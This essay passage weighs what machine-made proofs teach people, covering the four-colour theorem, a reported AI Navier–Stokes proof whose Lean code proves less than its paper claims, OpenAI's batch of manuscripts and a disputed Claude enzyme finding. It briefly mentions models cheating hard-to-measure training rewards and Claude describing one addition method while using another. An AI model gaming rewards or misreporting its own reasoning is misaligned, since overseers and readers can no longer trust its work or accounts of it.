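She may still not see why the theorem is true. For example, one can prove that $n^3 - n$ is a multiple of 6 for every whole number $n$ by checking the numbers from 0 to 5, since only the remainder when $n$ is divided by 6 matters. They give 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120, which are all multiples of 6. The proof is complete, but it makes the result look like a coincidence.

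A different proof starts from

$$n^3 - n = (n-1)\,n\,(n+1)$$

which is three whole numbers in a row multiplied together. One of them must be a multiple of 3, and at least one must be even. Anyone who follows this can also work out that four numbers in a row always multiply to a multiple of 24, because one is a multiple of 3, one is a multiple of 4 and another is even. The list of six cases doesn't help with that question.

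The proof of the four-colour theorem is more like the list. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. They listed arrangements of regions and showed that every map must contain at least one of them, but that none can occur in the smallest map that needs a fifth colour. Therefore no map needs a fifth colour.

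For a region with three neighbours, the second part is easy. Once the rest of the map is coloured with four colours, the neighbours use at most three of them, which leaves one for the region. Appel and Haken's arrangements are far more complicated, and there are 1,834 of them. *The Uses of Argument in Mathematics* explains that a person could check by hand that every map contains one of the arrangements, but could not check all the colouring arguments. According to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), nobody has since found a proof that people can check without a computer.

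The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the proof had made mathematics partly an experimental science, because people had to trust that a program had run correctly. Haken was less worried. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), the mathematician Alexander Gamburd quotes him as saying that the computer could have printed the whole proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?"

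William Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), argued that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the proof. Mathematicians believed the theorem but still wanted to understand it. He compared them to people who get their first computer, print a table of the first 10,000 primes and find that it isn't what they wanted. In his view, mathematicians succeed when their work helps people think more clearly, so a theorem that doesn't help anyone do that is only a small success.

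Thurston also described how this kind of understanding spreads. Specialists in the same area can often explain a major proof to each other in minutes, with gestures and sketches. Explaining the same proof in a talk takes an hour, and the written version is 15 or 20 pages long and takes a specialist hours or days to read. Readers who know the area look for the ideas behind the formulas, and often find it easier to work out the details themselves than to read them.

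*Passages of Proof* objects that how much a proof explains depends partly on the reader, and it does, since a proof that helps a specialist may only confuse a student. But it isn't just a matter of taste, because the second proof about $n^3 - n$ enables readers to answer a new question, and a teacher could easily test whether they can.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth flow can ever break down, for instance by part of it reaching infinite speed. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can. About 10,000 AI agents had worked for 88 hours to produce a 166-page paper, and OpenAI also released a 616,000-line version in Lean.

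Two weeks later, mathematicians accepted the result because the Lean code had passed, but they had learned very little from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. He thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

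Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge, who later announced the Riemann proof, had been working on the same problem with AI tools. Their paper was hurried too, and Buckmaster says he isn't happy with it. But Gamburd recounts Terence Tao's report that Buckmaster explained its main ideas to him by telephone in half an hour. This closely matches Thurston's description of how specialists talk. Both proofs relied heavily on machines, but in this case there was a person who knew which ideas mattered.

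Whether OpenAI's machine found its ideas independently is disputed. Buckmaster believes the company, or its agents, knew far more about his approach than it has admitted. OpenAI denies using his and Alpöge's prompts or proofs.

In October it also became clear that the Lean code had not checked exactly what people assumed. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the code with the paper and finds that they don't match. In at least one place, Lemma 8.6, the paper claims more than the code proves. For example, suppose a paper claims that an error is always below 1 percent, but the code proves only that it is below 10 percent. If 10 percent is small enough for the rest of the argument, the code will pass and the theorem will be true, but the paper's 1 percent claim could still be false.

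Anders Hansen of Cambridge, who led a study of the mismatch, thinks the code probably contains a correct solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, mathematicians who struggled through the 166 pages were not reading the proof that Lean checked. Reading the code instead would take them three and a half years at a line a minute, eight hours a day.

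### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, covering 372 groups of results. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* in The Indian Express. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, far less than the Navier–Stokes effort.

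About 42 percent of the main results in OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For the rest, mathematicians have to check the written argument. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

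Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it is weak evidence of how many errors remain, because few people could have read many of the manuscripts in a day. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, he also says people should treat the claim about single prompts as unverified until others can repeat the results with the model.

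Mathematicians disagree about how much they can learn from the manuscripts. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University thought some were so badly written that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at were better at citing other people's work. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release began a new era for mathematics and was more important than the Navier–Stokes proof. He and the critics could both be right, since a result can be important before anyone has explained it well.

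Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve, as well as those it solved. This would give an honest record of the model's performance and help show its limits. If most of the failures were problems that need new concepts, that would suggest the model is best at combining known methods. If they closely resembled the successes, more attempts might be enough to solve them.

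Several mathematicians also doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specialised or went against what experts expected. They suspected the model had posed these questions itself. OpenAI did not reply when *Scientific American* asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model did part of what Deutsch considers the most important kind of thinking, choosing what to work on.

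On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. It released the model's output for two but withheld a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Until then, mathematicians outside the committee can't check or understand it, so they have good reason to wait before accepting the claim.

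### Whether machine proofs will become unreadable

Gamburd arranges these cases as steps on a staircase. In the four-colour proof, a machine did the tedious part, but people devised the strategy and understood it. People also devised the strategy for Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, which a proof checker confirmed in 2014. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is a step higher, because a machine assembled the strategy from earlier human work and, as far as Gamburd knew in September, nobody had read the whole paper. He expects the next step to be proofs so long and tangled that nobody could understand them in a lifetime.

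He gives a good reason to expect this. Training rewards a model when the proof checker accepts its proof, and the checker accepts any valid proof, however ugly. But developers could also reward shorter proofs, or proofs that help a reader solve related problems. Such rewards would be harder to measure and easier for the model to cheat, but they would probably have some effect. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, said at the Royal Society in October that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

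People can also improve a proof after somebody has found it. The complaints about the Navier–Stokes paper came within weeks, and its critics called it badly written, so the complaints are weak evidence of anything like cognitive closure. A proof can be unreadable because it is unclear or very long, even if people could form every idea in it.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a test for whether machines are producing something better than successful searches. He wanted to see theorems proved by methods that are new and surprising but "with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural". A machine can pass only if people come to understand its method, so a brilliant proof that people could never understand would fail. The test is therefore a good way to judge whether a machine has helped mathematicians, but not how much the machine can do.

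Peter Sarnak, a number theorist, suggested asking a machine whether a particular conjecture by Srinivasa Ramanujan is true, without giving the machine any outside data or theory. The known proof relies on theories that mathematicians built over many decades. Sarnak expects the machine to fail because it would have to invent theories like these. If it succeeded without such theories, he says, mathematicians would know that the conjecture was true without understanding why. But it might succeed by inventing its own theories, which would give people something to learn.

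### A disputed enzyme discovery

Fields outside mathematics often have no equivalent of Lean, and it can even be unclear whether a discovery is new. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA) and a repeating pattern of DNA next to the enzyme's gene. This arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes.

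Anthropic's scientists had asked Claude to look for "interesting new examples" of such enzymes. About 950 agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to 20, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. One of the agents noticed the repeating pattern. Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks or months to do this kind of analysis.

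Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years and had found the pattern more than a year earlier. The group hadn't published, but had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his concern that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't see them.

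NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* points out that no evidence has emerged that Mestre's work reached Claude. Outsiders can't rule this out, because they can't inspect the training data and Anthropic did not publish its exact prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, and claims only the pattern beside it as new.

Mestre found the pattern first, but if Claude found it independently, its performance is no less impressive. A student who rediscovers a theorem shows as much ability as the person who discovered it. But if Mestre's findings were in the training data, Claude might only have recognised something it had already seen. We can't tell from the public result which of these happened.

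The dispute is about who noticed the pattern, and so far nobody has claimed to understand what the system does. Anthropic's scientists have not worked out its function or shown that it can edit genes. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results very interesting but preliminary. Finding out more will take experiments on real molecules. A thousand extra agents can plan those experiments but can't speed them up much.

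### Sources of understanding and illusions of it

In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), Mario Krenn and colleagues described three ways a machine could help scientists understand the world. It could work like a microscope and show them things they could not otherwise observe. It could suggest surprising ideas, which they would have to make sense of themselves. Or it could understand something itself and teach them. Krenn and colleagues knew of many examples of the first two, but of no machine that had done the third.

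Krenn and colleagues based the third role on de Regt's account, particularly his idea that scientists who understand a theory can see roughly what follows from it without a full calculation. They proposed a test in which a teacher, who may be a person or a machine, explains a theory to a student. A referee then questions the student and the teacher separately. If the referee finds no difference in quality between their explanations, Krenn and colleagues conclude that the teacher understands the theory.

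By this standard, AlphaZero did only part of the job. It supplied the ideas and the examples, but people had to find the concepts inside it and arrange the lessons, and it couldn't answer the grandmasters' questions in words. A language model can answer questions, but Claude's account of how it adds 36 and 59 shows that a model can explain one method well while using another. This may not matter much for teaching, since a pupil who learns to carry the 1 understands addition even if her teacher uses a different method.

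In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett argue that AI tools may lead scientists to believe they understand more than they do. A scientist whose model predicts something accurately may think she can explain it. She may also believe that she is considering every possible hypothesis when she is considering only those that suit the tools, or that a tool's output is free of its makers' assumptions. Messeri and Crockett fear that scientists could produce more while understanding less.

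The reaction to the Navier–Stokes proof is evidence against the simplest version of this worry. Mathematicians noticed at once that they didn't understand the proof, and told reporters so. They have a long tradition of asking for more than a correct answer, and a 166-page paper that nobody can follow doesn't create much of an illusion of understanding. A clear and friendly explanation would be more dangerous, because someone could read a well-written paper with a Lean certificate attached and be confident that she understood a verified proof, when the certificate belonged to a different argument.

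Krenn's hopes about what machines could do for scientists are compatible with Messeri and Crockett's fears about what scientists might wrongly believe about themselves. Both papers appeared before machines were solving famous open problems, and neither measured how much anyone understood.

Qianyue Hao and colleagues later analysed tens of millions of research papers to look for effects across science. They found that scientists who use AI publish more and receive more citations, but that AI research covers a narrower range of topics. This fits the warning about scientists who consider only the hypotheses that suit their tools. But AI is most useful where there is already plenty of data, so some of the narrowing may come from the fields that adopted it first. Counting papers and topics also can't show whether the scientists understand their subjects any better or worse. To test that, researchers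 would have to give scientists new problems and see what they can work out without the machine, as Schut and colleagues did with the grandmasters.
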